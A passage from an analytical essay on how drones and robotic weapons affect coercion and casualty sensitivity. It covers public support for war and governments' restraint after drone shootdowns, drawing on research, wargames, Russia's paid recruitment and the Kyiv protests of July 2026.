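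Mogadishu is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the Americans who died there were soldiers on the battlefield, where machines would have spared them. The case shows that a government with little at stake may leave when its soldiers die, but it doesn't show that killing civilians at home has the same effect. Al-Qaeda's attacks in September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, and the United States responded by fighting in Afghanistan for twenty years. In the example, an attack that adds 3 a month to A's costs but also doubles the value of A's aim to 200 lets A last more than 28 months, longer than if B had not attacked A's cities.

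The exposed side cannot always leave the battlefield. Gartzke notes that drones have worked against insurgents partly because the insurgents still had to fight local opponents in more traditional ways. A militia that hides from a foreign power's drones may lose its villages to the local army, so it has to come out and fight, and then the drones can find it. This helps the foreign power, but relying on local soldiers brings back some of the risk that the machines removed. Those soldiers can die, and their deaths may turn their own government against the war even if the foreign power's public never notices.

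### Strength that can last, or weak commitment

Zegart and Gartzke draw opposite conclusions about a government that risks none of its own people. If Zegart is right, its enemies should expect it to keep fighting for as long as it likes, but if Gartzke is right, they should suspect that it doesn't care very much. Whether the exposed side gives in or holds out depends largely on which of these it believes.

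Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain's book *Cheap Threats* (2016) agrees with Gartzke on this point, and Sechser examines its evidence in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*. Towards the end of the Cold War, the United States began to make using force less of a burden for itself by relying on an all-volunteer army, contractors, precision air power, drones, help from allies and borrowing. Chamberlain argues that this made American threats uninformative, because a country that was bluffing could make them too. She finds that 55% of the American threats she studied from the Cold War succeeded, compared with 25% of those made afterwards.

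Sechser is not persuaded by these figures. They come from only 19 threats, 11 of them during the Cold War, and he doubts three of the successes:

- In 1953 the United States supposedly used a secret nuclear threat to make China accept its terms for an armistice in Korea. There is no evidence that the threat ever reached Chinese officials.
- In 1970 Syria stopped its invasion of Jordan after the United States sent ships to the Mediterranean. The ships were there to deter the Soviet Union, and what stopped the Syrian tanks was mechanical breakdown and fierce Jordanian resistance.
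- After the American bombing of Hanoi and Haiphong in 1972, North Vietnam signed a peace agreement. It had accepted virtually the same agreement three months earlier.

Without these three, the Cold War success rate falls to 27%, almost the same as the rate for the later period. On this evidence, threats that demanded a lot from the side making them worked no better than threats that demanded little.

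Sechser also argues that if the United States could use force with little sacrifice, as Chamberlain's theory holds, its enemies should have had no reason to doubt that it would. Chamberlain's answer is that they doubted how long it would keep fighting. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi expected the Americans to "drop a few bombs and go home". But a country that loses little by bombing can keep bombing. Sechser concludes that using force still required too much sacrifice, because defeating a stubborn government would have taken a long ground war that the United States did not want. In 2011 President Obama said publicly that he would not send ground troops to Libya. By protecting its soldiers, the United States may have shown its enemies how little it was prepared to suffer. Gaddafi held out and lost anyway, because Libyan rebels fought on the ground while NATO aircraft bombed his forces.

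There is better evidence on whether the type of force matters. Post's *Flying to Fail* (2019) compared military demonstrations by air, sea and land in 210 attempts to compel another state to do something. Threats backed by air power were less likely to succeed than those backed by ships or troops. Post argues that this is because air power is cheaper, commits leaders less at home, adds less risk of a clash and does less to change the balance of power. The first three reasons apply at least as well to drones.

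This evidence is more useful here than a survey of officers because it shows what states did, and it favours the weak-commitment reading. However, governments probably send aircraft when they care less, in which case the same government might have failed with troops too. Mobilising aircraft during a dispute is also different from keeping drones over a country for years, which is what Zegart has in mind. Walsh (2018), in *Is Technology the Answer?*, observes that researchers know little about how well drones compel or deter insurgents.

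Soldiers may not make threats very believable either. *The Truth About Tripwires* argues that small deployments do not deter aggression, and that Schelling was wrong to conflate pride, honour and prestige when he explained why the deaths of a few troops would force a government to fight. If so, a government that replaces a small garrison with machines loses less credibility than Cold War strategists would have expected.

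The outcome probably depends largely on what the attacker demands. If it wants a militia to stop launching rockets from a particular valley, drones can watch the valley and strike launchers for years, so the militia should take the threat seriously even though the attacker risks few lives in carrying it out. If it wants a government to step down, drones can kill ministers, but somebody has to run the country afterwards, and an attacker that won't send anyone has shown the limit of its commitment. Zegart's argument fits the first demand better, and Sechser's fits the second.

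Ground robots could make occupation easier. Gartzke points out that holding down a population takes a great deal of labour, and that "heavy bombers and submarines are pretty poor at crowd control". He thinks cheap automated ground systems could patrol and do the other routine work of occupation, and notes that Israel already patrols its borders with remotely controlled systems. If machines could occupy a city, an attacker could enforce demands that today require soldiers. That would weaken Sechser's reason for doubting that attackers can do so, and give the people of the city much less reason to expect the attacker to go home. But robots are still a long way from being able to govern, and an occupier needs local officials and police, whom a resistance can kill.

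### What each view predicts

| | If the exposed side gives in | If the exposed side holds out |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the war | Short, or no war at all, once the exposed side believes that the machines will keep coming | Long and at low intensity, because the exposed side avoids battle and learns slowly how much the attacker cares |
| Choice of targets | The exposed side attacks machines and bases for a while, then stops | The exposed side turns to civilians, leaders, supply lines and allies |
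| Terms of settlement | Close to what the attacker demanded | A compromise, the attacker's withdrawal, or no settlement and more fighting later |

In the earlier bargaining example, machines raised the smallest share that A would accept from 0.40 to 0.58. If B can restore A's old cost of war by attacking A's people, A will again accept anything above 0.40. Attacks on civilians are then partly a way for B to regain the better terms it lost because of the machines.

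The length of a war is the least useful of these predictions for telling the two views apart. Roll Call quotes Zegart as saying that drones could keep up the pressure "for as long as victory takes", which could be a long time if the exposed side is stubborn. A ten-year war would fit Zegart's argument well if the exposed side finally accepted the attacker's terms, but it would fit Gartzke's much better if the attacker went home with nothing. It is more useful to know who stopped first, what they got, and whether the exposed side had moved its attacks away from the battlefield.

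The exposed side can also try to end its exposure. Stanford News reports Zegart's view that adversaries facing a new weapon have always had to concede or innovate, and that the more states use drones for coercion, the more likely others are to develop countermeasures. An exposed side might therefore hold out for a year because it expects to have its own jammers, interceptors or drones by then. This would look like great determination, but it would require only a reasonable guess about when the weapons would arrive.

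Each view allows for some of the outcomes the other predicts. Gartzke accepts that less determined opponents will concede, often before any fighting, because everyone can see who would win in open combat. He thinks this happened after the Gulf War of 1991, when weaker states avoided disputes that might provoke the United States, and the more determined ones looked for ways to fight that American forces were bad at countering. A government that gave way after one warning may not appear in any list of wars, so those lists will make exposed sides look more stubborn than they usually are.

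## How much a country's own dead affect its support for war

Kaag, Kreps and Lin-Greenberg all expect machines to make governments use force more often. Their prediction depends on deaths reducing support for a war and on leaders caring about the lost support. Political scientists call the first effect casualty sensitivity, meaning how much a public's or a leader's support for a war falls as their own side's losses rise. They have studied it mainly in the United States.

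### Support and the number of casualties

John Mueller, who also studied how much North Vietnam was willing to lose, compared American polls from the Korean and Vietnam wars in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973). Support began at a similar level in both wars and fell by about 15 percentage points each time American casualties rose tenfold. With N for total casualties so far and a for a constant, this is:

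support = a − 15 × log₁₀(N)

Early casualties therefore reduce support for a war more than later ones do. Another 1,000 casualties lower support by 4.5 points if a country has already had 1,000, but by only about 0.1 points if it has had 50,000.

The formula also gives a rough idea of what machines might be worth to a government at war.

| Reduction in casualties | Gain in support |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 points |
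| 90% | 15 points |
| 99% | 30 points |

Suppose 65% of the public supports a war after 1,000 casualties. Under the formula, support falls to 50% at 10,000. A country that loses 500 people a month reaches that number after 20 months, while one that loses 50 a month takes more than 16 years. The formula gives no value for a war with no casualties, because zero has no logarithm. So it cannot predict how voters would react to a war that only machines fight, which is the case that worries Simmons-Edler and colleagues most.

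Total casualties are also a flawed measure. They can only go up during a war, and so can its length, its financial cost and the number of broken promises. A formula based on the total therefore cannot easily separate the effect of casualties from the effects of these other factors, and it can never predict that support will recover. Scott Gartner and Gary Segura argued in *War, Casualties, and Public Opinion* (1998) that recent losses explain opinion better while losses are accelerating, and that the total explains it better once they slow down. If so, a government could win back some support by using machines to reduce its losses in the middle of a war.

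The 15-point figure comes from two wars in which the United States drafted soldiers to fight communist armies. Mueller found that support for the war in Iraq was lower at the same number of deaths. *The Iraq Syndrome* (2005) reports that by early 2005, when about 1,500 Americans had died, as many people thought the war a mistake as had thought so about Vietnam in early 1968, when nearly 20,000 had died. Under the 1973 formula, a thirteenfold difference in deaths corresponds to a difference of about 17 points in support. Mueller thought that Americans valued the stakes in Iraq less.

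Cutting casualties by 90% raises public support for a war by 15 points, but fighting for something the public cares about less can cancel the whole gain. The two effects may often occur together, because low losses attract countries to wars in which they have little at stake. This weakens the claim that machines make long wars politically easy.

American casualty rates fell sharply before any country had a robot army. Tikuisis (2015), in *The Decline of Combat Casualties*, divided the deaths in each American ground intervention by the peak number of troops and the length of the war. The rate was 57 deaths per 1,000 peak troops a year in the defence of South Korea in 1950, about 10 in Vietnam, 2.3 in Iraq and 1.8 in Afghanistan. Tikuisis credits better protection, better medical care and fighting from further away. The fitted rate halves every 17 years and reaches one death per 1,000 troops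 a year in 2025.

The trend is weaker than it looks because the curve rests on 11 cases and depends heavily on two of them, both from Korea. Without those two, the same calculation gives a halving time of about 41 years, and the correlation between the year and the death rate falls from 0.63 to 0.24, which is indistinguishable from chance with nine cases. Tikuisis's forecast also excludes wars between equals, the kind Ukraine has been fighting since 2022.

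Tikuisis assumes that wars that cost money but not lives should be easier to sustain politically. Afghanistan partly supports this, since the United States stayed for twenty years. In Iraq the death rate was a quarter of Vietnam's, yet the public turned against the war at a much lower death toll. Walsh and Schulzke (2018) note in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* that support fell as casualties rose in all three wars. Americans reacted to deaths even when there were far fewer than in the past, so the number of deaths the public considers heavy may fall as casualties fall.

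### Deaths and the chance of winning

Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler dispute the idea that public support for a war depends only on the number of deaths. In *Success Matters* (2006) they reanalysed published polls on Iraq and ran their own, asking people how many American deaths they would accept. Tolerance depended on whether people thought the war was right and whether they thought the United States would win, and the expectation of winning mattered more.

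They also compared American deaths with President Bush's approval ratings. Deaths lowered his approval during the occupation of Iraq, when it was unclear what progress would look like, but not during the 2003 invasion or after the United States handed formal sovereignty to an Iraqi government in June 2004. On this view, the public will accept deaths that seem to be achieving something.

Adam Berinsky and James Druckman (2007) objected that people who support a war, often because their party does, may tell pollsters it is going well because they support it. Expected success would then result from support and could not explain it. In *Assuming the Costs of War* (2007), Berinsky found that many Americans did not know how many soldiers had died in Iraq, and that telling them the correct number did not noticeably change their support for the war. He thinks most people take their view from politicians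 they trust. If so, casualties can affect support mainly by giving the opposition a reason to speak against the war.

These accounts disagree about what machines would change. If support depends on how many of a country's own people die, machines raise it by reducing those deaths. If support depends on winning, machines raise it only if they help to win, and an endless campaign of strikes could lose support even with no deaths on the country's own side. Walsh and Schulzke point out that it is hard to show voters progress against insurgents, who seldom fight battles that anyone can clearly win. In their example, the Tet Offensive of 1968, the Vietnamese communists lost major engagements, but Americans still came away doubting that the war could be won. Drones do not make progress easier to show. If people follow politicians, critics in Congress have less to point to when no Americans are dying,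 but they can still criticize a war for being long and fruitless.

### Experiments that change the weapon

Polls taken during a war cannot show how much support the war would have had with another weapon, so researchers use survey experiments. They write versions of a story about a military operation that differ in one detail and give each version to a random group of people. If the groups are large enough, any difference in their answers comes from that detail.

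Walsh and Schulzke's book is based on such experiments, which the polling firm YouGov ran with American participants. They separate the operator's safety, which they call "pilot invulnerability", from selectivity, the ability to hit a particular person or building without harming people nearby. With older weapons, gaining one usually meant losing some of the other, because crews that flew higher to avoid ground fire dropped their bombs less accurately.

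Drones and ground troops differ in the risk to soldiers, but also in how large the operation seems and how likely it is to drag on. In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), an earlier monograph on their experiments, Walsh and Schulzke found that people were more willing to support force when it came from drones than from ground troops. A president could therefore expect more support for drone strikes than for an invasion, but measuring how much of the difference comes from the pilot's safety requires comparing drones with crewed aircraft doing the same job. The gap in support between drones and crewed aircraft should be smaller when the enemy has weak air defences, because the crews are then fairly safe too.

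The book finds overall that drones have "important but nuanced effects" on support. Its theory of why the effect might vary is that the public weighs what an operation might achieve against its cost, and drones change only the cost. People who think an operation's aim is worthless have no reason to support it just because it is safe, and people who think their country's survival is at stake may support an operation whatever the danger. Drones should therefore matter most for operations that people consider useful but not vital, such as strikes on a distant militant group.

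Foreign civilian deaths may also reduce support for war, but researchers disagree about how much they matter to Americans. According to Walsh and Schulzke, some studies find that these deaths hardly affect support, while more recent work suggests that many people care a good deal about avoiding them. American polls had found strong support for drone strikes, but Sarah Kreps showed in *Flying Under the Radar* (2014) that the questions often assumed the strikes hit militants and were legal. When she removed those assumptions from the questions, support fell. So a campaign that kills no Americans can still lose support at home if the public learns whom the strikes killed. Simmons-Edler and colleagues doubt that the public will find out if there are no soldiers or reporters on the ground.

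Weapons that choose their own targets are less popular than drones with a human pilot, but protecting soldiers can outweigh much of this dislike. In Michael Horowitz's experiments for *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Americans became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when doing so would protect American forces, and more willing to develop them when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka found in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024) that Americans' attitudes depended heavily on whether they thought the machine would make more mistakes than a human operator. Whether anyone could be held responsible for a mistake made no significant difference. If these answers are a guide, public dislike of "killer robots" will weaken as the weapons get more accurate and will be weakest where they replace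 soldiers under fire, so it is unlikely to replace the restraint that fear of casualties provides.

Participants in all of these experiments read a short, clear account of a fictional operation and gave their opinion once. They knew nobody involved and heard no politicians' views on it. Such experiments can show that the weapon affects opinion, and in which direction, but they are much less useful for estimating how large a president's majority would be six months into a war.

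### Whose deaths count

Mueller's formula treats every casualty alike, but people react more to the deaths of soldiers from their own area. *All Politics Are Local* (1997), by Gartner, Segura and Michael Wilkening, compared people's opinions of the Vietnam War with losses from their home counties and found that local deaths made people more likely to oppose the war. Douglas Kriner and Francis Shen found a similar pattern in the 2006 Senate elections, where Republicans, whose president had started the Iraq War, did worse in places that had lost more soldiers in it.

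*The Casualty Gap* (2010), by Kriner and Shen, traced American war dead to their home communities. It found that the dead in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq came disproportionately from places with lower incomes and less education, which was not the case in the Second World War. Most Americans don't know this. In a 2014 survey experiment by Kriner and Shen, people who were told about it became less willing to accept casualties. Inequality therefore weakens the restraint that casualties place on support for war, because the families with the most reason to object tend to have less political influence and everyone else can overlook how unfair the losses are.

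Conscription spreads the risk more widely. The best evidence comes from the lottery that the United States held in December 1969, which drew birth dates at random to decide which young men the army would call up first. In *Caught in the Draft* (2011), Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker followed men from the same high school year and found that those whose numbers made them likely to be drafted became more opposed to the war and more likely to vote Democratic than those with safe numbers. Because the numbers were random, the difference must have come from the risk of being drafted. Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky (2011) found in a survey experiment that the prospect of a draft lowers support for a war, and attributed this to self-interest.

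The United States ended the draft in 1973. Since then it has also shifted much of the dying to people American voters rarely hear about. Brown University's Costs of War project estimates that about 8,000 American contractors and 7,000 soldiers died in the wars after September 2001. In Afghanistan, about 2,400 American service members died, compared with at least 66,000 Afghan soldiers and police. A president can therefore reduce politically damaging deaths without using machines, by hiring contractors or relying on allies. Machines continue a shift that was already well under way, so they probably add less to the danger in a country like the United States than a comparison with a conscript army would suggest.

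### Russia pays for its soldiers

During its war in Ukraine, Russia has moved from forcing people to fight to paying them to enlist. In September 2022 President Putin ordered the mobilisation of 300,000 reservists. Police detained more than 1,300 protesters on the first day, according to the monitoring group OVD-Info, and hundreds of thousands of people left the country. The Levada Center, Russia's main independent pollster, found that the share of Russians who preferred peace talks to continued fighting rose from 48% in September to 57% in October. By February 2023 it had fallen back to about 50%.

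The Kremlin has avoided another large mobilisation and offered money instead. In the summer of 2024 it raised the federal bonus for signing a contract from 195,000 to 400,000 roubles, and regional governments added their own. The city of Moscow offered 1.9 million roubles, nearly two years' pay at the average Russian wage. By the government's figures, more than 400,000 people signed contracts in each of 2024 and 2025. The army and the Wagner mercenary company had also recruited tens of thousands of prisoners, and North Korea sent more than 10,000 soldiers to fight in Russia's Kursk region.

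Russia's war dead come disproportionately from poorer regions. Journalists at Mediazona and the BBC's Russian service, who identify dead soldiers by name from obituaries and other public records, have found the largest number in Bashkortostan and very high death rates in Tuva and Buryatia. Moscow has lost few people for its size. Large bonuses matter most where wages are low, so recruiting with them concentrates deaths in regions far from the capital, even if nobody intends it.

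Few families of Russian volunteers have protested. The most visible movement of soldiers' relatives, *Put Domoy* ("The Way Home"), was begun in 2023 by wives of mobilised men, who demanded that their husbands come home. One would expect this if people judge the death of a man who signed a contract differently from that of a man who was ordered to fight. But Russia has also criminalised "discrediting" the army and labelled leaders of the movement foreign agents, so fear of prison would keep people quiet even if they judged both deaths the same way.

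Public opinion may also matter little in such a country. In Levada's August 2025 poll, 66% of Russians wanted peace talks and 27% wanted to go on fighting, a larger majority for talks than during the mobilisation, but the war continued. Most Russians in the same poll still said that they supported the army, so wanting talks does not necessarily mean opposing the government.

Paying volunteers shifts much of the burden of casualties from politics to the government's budget. A government that loses men faster than it can recruit them has to raise its offer. At 2 million roubles each, 400,000 recruits cost 800 billion roubles in bonuses alone, and each increase applies to everyone who signs afterwards. The government also has to pay the families of the dead. If Russia replaced some of these soldiers with machines, it would save money and ease its shortage of men, and it might never need another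 mobilisation. It would probably gain much less in public support, because paying volunteers had already prevented most of the loss of support that casualties would cause.

### The Kyiv protests of July 2026

Ukraine relies heavily on conscription, and its people can protest. Thousands protested in July 2026, and the commander-in-chief, General Oleksandr Syrskyi, lost his job. Losses were clearly among the protesters' complaints, but a different grievance started the protests.

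President Zelensky had removed the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, after six months in the post. Fedorov, 35, was very popular and had promoted drones and robots. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Zelensky sacks army chief after days of protests*, he accused General Syrskyi of blocking reforms and pressing Zelensky to dismiss him, which Syrskyi denied. The Kyiv Independent reports that Fedorov also accused Syrskyi of spreading a culture of lies. Fedorov's supporters protested, and their anger soon turned on Syrskyi. He was the main target when nearly 10,000 people gathered in central Kyiv on 18 July, according to Kostezh (2026) in *Kyiv Protests Grow*.

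Several accounts connect this anger to the dead. Il Post's *Le proteste in Ucraina ora sono contro il generale Oleksandr Syrsky* (2026) describes a placard that equated Fedorov with more Russian dead and Syrskyi with more Ukrainian dead. Protesters used Syrskyi's nicknames "the butcher" and "General 200", the latter from the Soviet military code for soldiers killed. One woman's sign said that her father was at the front and that she was there to be angry on his behalf. Chronicle.lu's *Ukrainians Protest for 2nd Day, Call to Replace Army Chief* (2026) reports that some service members also blamed Syrskyi's rigid command style for high losses, and PBS's *Tech innovator and old guard general are focus of Ukraine's political crisis* mentions complaints from soldiers and veterans about costly front-line assaults. The Warsaw think tank OSW (2026) itself attributes to Syrskyi a "disregard for human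 losses".

Protesters also objected to Soviet-style command, stalled reforms and the treatment of soldiers who spoke out. These complaints can't be separated from the losses, because people blamed the losses on the style of command. ABC News' *Ukraine's Zelenskyy fires military chief after protests and names a replacement* (2026) reports that Zelensky dismissed Syrskyi on 21 July and appointed Mykhailo Drapatyi to replace him.

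The protests show that people can be sensitive to casualties without opposing a war. The crowds wanted Ukraine to keep fighting, but to risk fewer soldiers and use more machines. Fedorov responded to Drapatyi's appointment by calling for action to preserve soldiers' lives and for more robotic warfare, according to PBS's *Ukraine's Zelenskyy fires his army chief after protests and names a replacement*. A country defending itself against invasion has few acceptable alternatives to fighting, so people direct their anger about deaths at how its generals fight. This fits what Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler would expect of people who think a war is right. It also suggests that pressure over casualties can speed up the replacement of soldiers with machines.

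Support for a war is also different from willingness to serve in it. PBS's *Ukrainians protest Zelenskyy's ouster of his popular defense minister* gives Fedorov's figures of about 200,000 desertions and some 2 million people avoiding the draft. Many of those 2 million may want Ukraine to win, but for a government short of soldiers, whether they serve matters at least as much as whether they tell pollsters they support the war.

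The new command has at least changed what it promises. In December 2026 Drapatyi told journalists that Ukraine's monthly losses had fallen by 25% in four months, although its forces were attacking on two fronts. *Ukraine's military losses fell by 25% over past 4 months* (Fenbert, 2026) quotes him as rejecting "sacrificing a whole bunch of men for every single position". He also mentioned ten evacuations of wounded soldiers by heavy drone, a method the army first announced in October. Ukraine does not publish its losses, so outsiders cannot check the figure, and Drapatyi has an obvious interest in reporting a low one. Even if he is right, the season or Russian behaviour may explain the fall as much as the change of general does. But he is advertising lower losses after such protests, so he evidently thinks the public is watching them.

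### From opinion to decisions

Leaders in at least some democracies respond to public opinion on the use of force. Michael Tomz, Jessica Weeks and Keren Yarhi-Milo (2020) ran an experiment on members of the Israeli parliament, a much better sample for this purpose than the general public. Members who read that the public favoured a military operation were substantially more willing to approve it than those who read that the public opposed it. The decisions were hypothetical, though, and a politician in a real crisis also hears from generals, allies and rivals.

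Some leaders choose machines partly to avoid casualties. Bennett (2024), in *Changing the Calculus of War*, used documents and surveys to study why political and military elites in Britain, Israel and Australia adopt uncrewed weapons. Aversion to casualties explained the choice well in Britain and Israel, but the search for a strategic advantage seemed to matter more in Australia. These findings don't show that the weapons make states more willing to fight, since a government might buy drones to protect its pilots and still fight the same wars it would have fought without them.

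Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider argue in *Presidential Risk Orientation and Force Employment Decisions* (2017) that a president's own attitude to risk also shapes the choice between crewed and uncrewed weapons. When they surveyed American troops who call in air strikes, they found that these troops preferred crewed aircraft when soldiers on the ground were in danger. A president who wants to avoid losing a pilot may therefore choose a weapon that infantry under fire would not have chosen.

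The American air campaign in Libya in 2011 is the clearest case of low risk to a country's own forces weakening a legal limit on war. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, unless Congress approves them. President Obama's lawyers argued that the law did not apply, partly because no American ground troops were involved and there was little risk of American casualties. The House of Representatives then voted against authorising the operation, but it also voted down a bill to restrict its funding, and the strikes, some of them flown by drones, continued. The lawyers' argument depended on the low risk to Americans, so it would have applied equally to crewed aircraft flying above weak air defences. It applies more strongly to an army of machines, which could fight a much larger war without putting any of its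 own side's soldiers at risk.

Public opinion usually restrains leaders by making them expect a backlash, and surveys have difficulty measuring that expectation. A president may cancel a raid for fear of how the public would react to a helicopter crash, even if 60% of voters would have approved the raid beforehand. Polls would then understate the restraint. They would overstate it where the public would disapprove but never finds out, or where it cannot remove its leaders.

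The bargaining model shows why the effect of machines should differ so much between governments. In the earlier example, A had a 60% chance of winning and a war cost it 0.2. Suppose soldiers' deaths account for 0.16 of this cost and money for the other 0.04, machines prevent 90% of the deaths, and A already holds half of the prize.

| How much of the cost of deaths the leaders feel | Value of war to them with soldiers | Value of war to them with machines |
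|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| A quarter of it | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Leaders who feel the full loss from their soldiers' deaths would keep their half rather than fight with soldiers, but would fight if they had machines. Leaders who feel only a quarter of that loss would already fight with soldiers, so machines add little to their willingness. On these numbers, machines remove the most restraint in democracies with conscripts, less in democracies with volunteers, and the least where a ruler hires soldiers from poor regions and jails critics. The warning that autonomous weapons will make war easier for leaders therefore applies most to the governments that are now most careful with their soldiers' lives.

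For the other governments, machines matter more because they make losses easier to replace. A ruler who hardly minds losing soldiers still has to find new ones, and this costs more as willing men become scarce. Factories can replace drones without signing bonuses, pensions or a second mobilisation. Such a ruler might start no more wars than before, but could keep fighting one for longer.

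## What governments do when a machine is shot down

If leaders fear a backlash over dead soldiers, they should find it easier not to respond to an attack that destroyed only a machine. Lin-Greenberg's theory of remote-controlled restraint predicts this. He tested it in the autumn of 2017 with seven wargames at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard, using 28 players who had military experience (Lin-Greenberg 2019, *Game of Drones*).

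### The wargames

Each team of three to five people played the planning staff of an American air operations centre. In the scenario, an invented autocracy called Katunia contests a border region with Dakastan, an invented American ally. A Katunian missile shoots down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and most of the wreckage lands in Katunian-controlled territory. Four teams read that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone, while the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 Liberty and that all four people on board had died. The rest of the scenario was identical, and Lin-Greenberg assigned players to the two versions at random. The teams had 30 minutes to write a plan for a senior commander while a note-taker recorded what they said.

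None of the four teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, but all three that lost a crew did. One drone team moved its flights back from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack. Another wanted to condemn Katunia at the United Nations, threaten sanctions and send fighter jets to escort later drones. The third chose a formal protest, a higher state of alert and another reconnaissance flight, and the fourth planned a show of force near the border.

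Of the three teams that lost a crew, one chose to destroy a single missile site, another to bomb military hangars, and the third to attack any Katunian forces that interfered with recovering the bodies. Two of the teams sent troops into Katunia to bring the bodies back. Even so, the teams chose targets they thought would limit Katunian deaths, because they did not want a war either.

The players who lost a drone joked about it. One asked, "Where do you bury the survivors?" and another suggested sending Katunia a bill. An Army colonel on one of the other teams said, "The gloves are off." The drone teams still thought they could not ignore the attack, and several players worried that Katunia would shoot again, perhaps at an aircraft with people in it. They thought air strikes would probably make Katunia retaliate, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator".

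Lin-Greenberg went through the notes to see which considerations each team had raised.

| | Teams that lost a drone (4) | Teams that lost a crew (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate too far | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

Lin-Greenberg expected teams that lost a drone to worry less about their reputation, but the last row shows that they worried about it roughly as much as the others did. So fear of looking weak cannot explain why only one group chose strikes. The drone teams thought escorts and a show of force would be enough to protect their reputation, while the other teams thought four deaths required using force.

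The result is unlikely to be luck, even with only seven teams. If three of the seven would have chosen strikes whichever version they read, the chance that exactly those three drew the crewed version is 1 in 35, because there are 35 ways to pick three teams out of seven. The size of the difference is much less certain. Even if a third of all such teams would strike after losing a drone, four teams in a row would decline about 20% of the time.

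### The survey and the limits of both tests

In the games, the crewed aircraft differed from the drone in two ways. It had people on board, and those people died. Lin-Greenberg separated the two in a survey of 158 American military officers, who read a similar story and chose one of five responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited air strike on the missile site. Some read about a drone, and the rest read about a crewed aircraft whose pilot had been killed, captured or rescued.

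On average, officers chose milder responses to the loss of the drone than to the loss of the crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived. Deaths therefore explain only part of the difference. Officers may think that firing at a person is worse than firing at a machine, whatever the result. If so, better ejector seats and rescue teams would calm a crisis less than removing the pilot would.

Neither test shows how a president would decide. All the participants were American and had served in the military, and Lin-Greenberg suggests repeating the games with civilian officials and with people from other countries. Politicians may be more sensitive to an angry public than officers are, which could widen the difference between how they respond to losing a drone and losing a crew. Lin-Greenberg also warns that players may take more risks in a game than in a real crisis, because nobody dies if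 they are wrong.

The drone in the games was also a minor loss. It was unarmed, cheap by military standards and old enough that one player joked Katunia was helping the Americans retire it. The teams lost only one drone, and Katunia followed a script instead of being played by an opposing team, so no team found out whether a mild response would encourage it to shoot down another.

### Shooting at drones more readily

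Restraint may also lead to more shootdowns, since players in Lin-Greenberg's other wargame fired at drones more readily when they expected no retaliation.

An earlier game with opposing teams had a similar result. In October 2015 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, brought together experts from armed forces, universities, the media and international organisations for two days. They played twelve scenarios against each other as two major powers, a minor power and an armed group, while referees decided the outcome of each move. According to CNAS's *Game of Drones*, the states did not hesitate to shoot down drones they found over their territory, and they risked little backlash for it. They also tried to escort drones out, as they would a crewed aircraft, but did not know how to contact the operator.

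This means the number of incidents can rise even if nobody flies more missions. Suppose a country flies 100 missions a year near a rival's border, and the rival fires on 2 of them when they have crews and on 10 when they don't. Switching to drones then reduces the risk of war only if each incident becomes less than a fifth as likely to start one.

In the CNAS game, some teams sent crewed aircraft when they needed to look determined, because sending a drone suggested hesitancy. This supports Gartzke's view that a government reveals little about its resolve when it risks only hardware. CNAS adds that a government might send a drone in the hope that a rival will shoot it down and look like the aggressor.

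Lin-Greenberg's 2025 book adds archival research and case studies of American and Israeli drone operations to the games. Schleusener reports that governments in these cases often treated shooting down a drone as a low-risk way to show displeasure, and that the side that lost the drone saw it as a manageable setback. In the 1960s, for example, China shot down a series of American reconnaissance drones and displayed the wreckage, and the United States did not retaliate.

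The publisher's summary of Lin-Greenberg's book says the findings "prove conclusively" that drones are far less destabilising than people commonly argue. But MIT News quotes Lin-Greenberg himself calling the trends "probabilistic rather than deterministic", and he accepts that leaders might start using drones against targets sure to provoke a major response.

### Shootdowns from 1969 to 2019

In 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone and a Russian jet within about a month of each other, which The World calls "a grim A-B test". After the drone was shot down in October, Russia's defence ministry said that its drones were operating as planned, in effect disowning the one that Turkey had destroyed. It could not disown a jet with two airmen aboard. Syrian rebels shot one of the airmen dead as he parachuted down, and a Russian marine died in the rescue. Russia responded by bombing Turkish-backed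 rebels and imposing economic sanctions on Turkey.

The order of the two incidents matters, though, because Russia had already let one shootdown pass by November, and a government that ignores one may feel that it has to respond to a second. A bomber on a combat mission is also a more valuable target than a small drone. The presence of the crew probably explains most of the difference in Russia's response, but one pair of cases isn't enough to measure its effect.

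North Korea's shootdown of an American EC-121 in April 1969 fits the theory less well than it first appears. Lin-Greenberg cites the American mobilisation that followed the deaths of all 31 people on board. President Nixon sent a large naval force to the Sea of Japan, but he never ordered it to attack. He resumed the reconnaissance flights with fighter escorts, which is close to what the drone teams recommended in the wargames. The United States was already fighting in Vietnam, and strikes on North Korea might have started a second war. Deaths create pressure to retaliate, but a government can resist that pressure if it fears escalation enough.

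The strongest single case is Iran's shooting down of a US Navy Global Hawk on 20 June 2019. The surveillance drone cost $130 million, about thirty times as much as a Predator. President Trump prepared strikes on three sites and then called them off. He said a general had told him the strikes would kill about 150 people, which would not be proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed drone. He also said that a person on board "would have made a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack, which American officials said had damaged Iran's ability to target oil tankers.

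Trump's explanation matches the theory almost exactly, and it comes from the person who made the decision. But he came within minutes of ordering an attack that none of the four drone teams had been willing to recommend. The estimate of Iranian deaths seems to have mattered as much as the lack of a pilot, and he might well have approved a strike on an unoccupied radar station if the general had offered him one.

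Lists of such incidents are also incomplete. A government can hide the loss of a drone if the other side keeps quiet too, and its restraint then goes unrecorded. Well-known cases may therefore make governments look more likely to retaliate for lost drones than they are.

### Europe and South Asia in 2025

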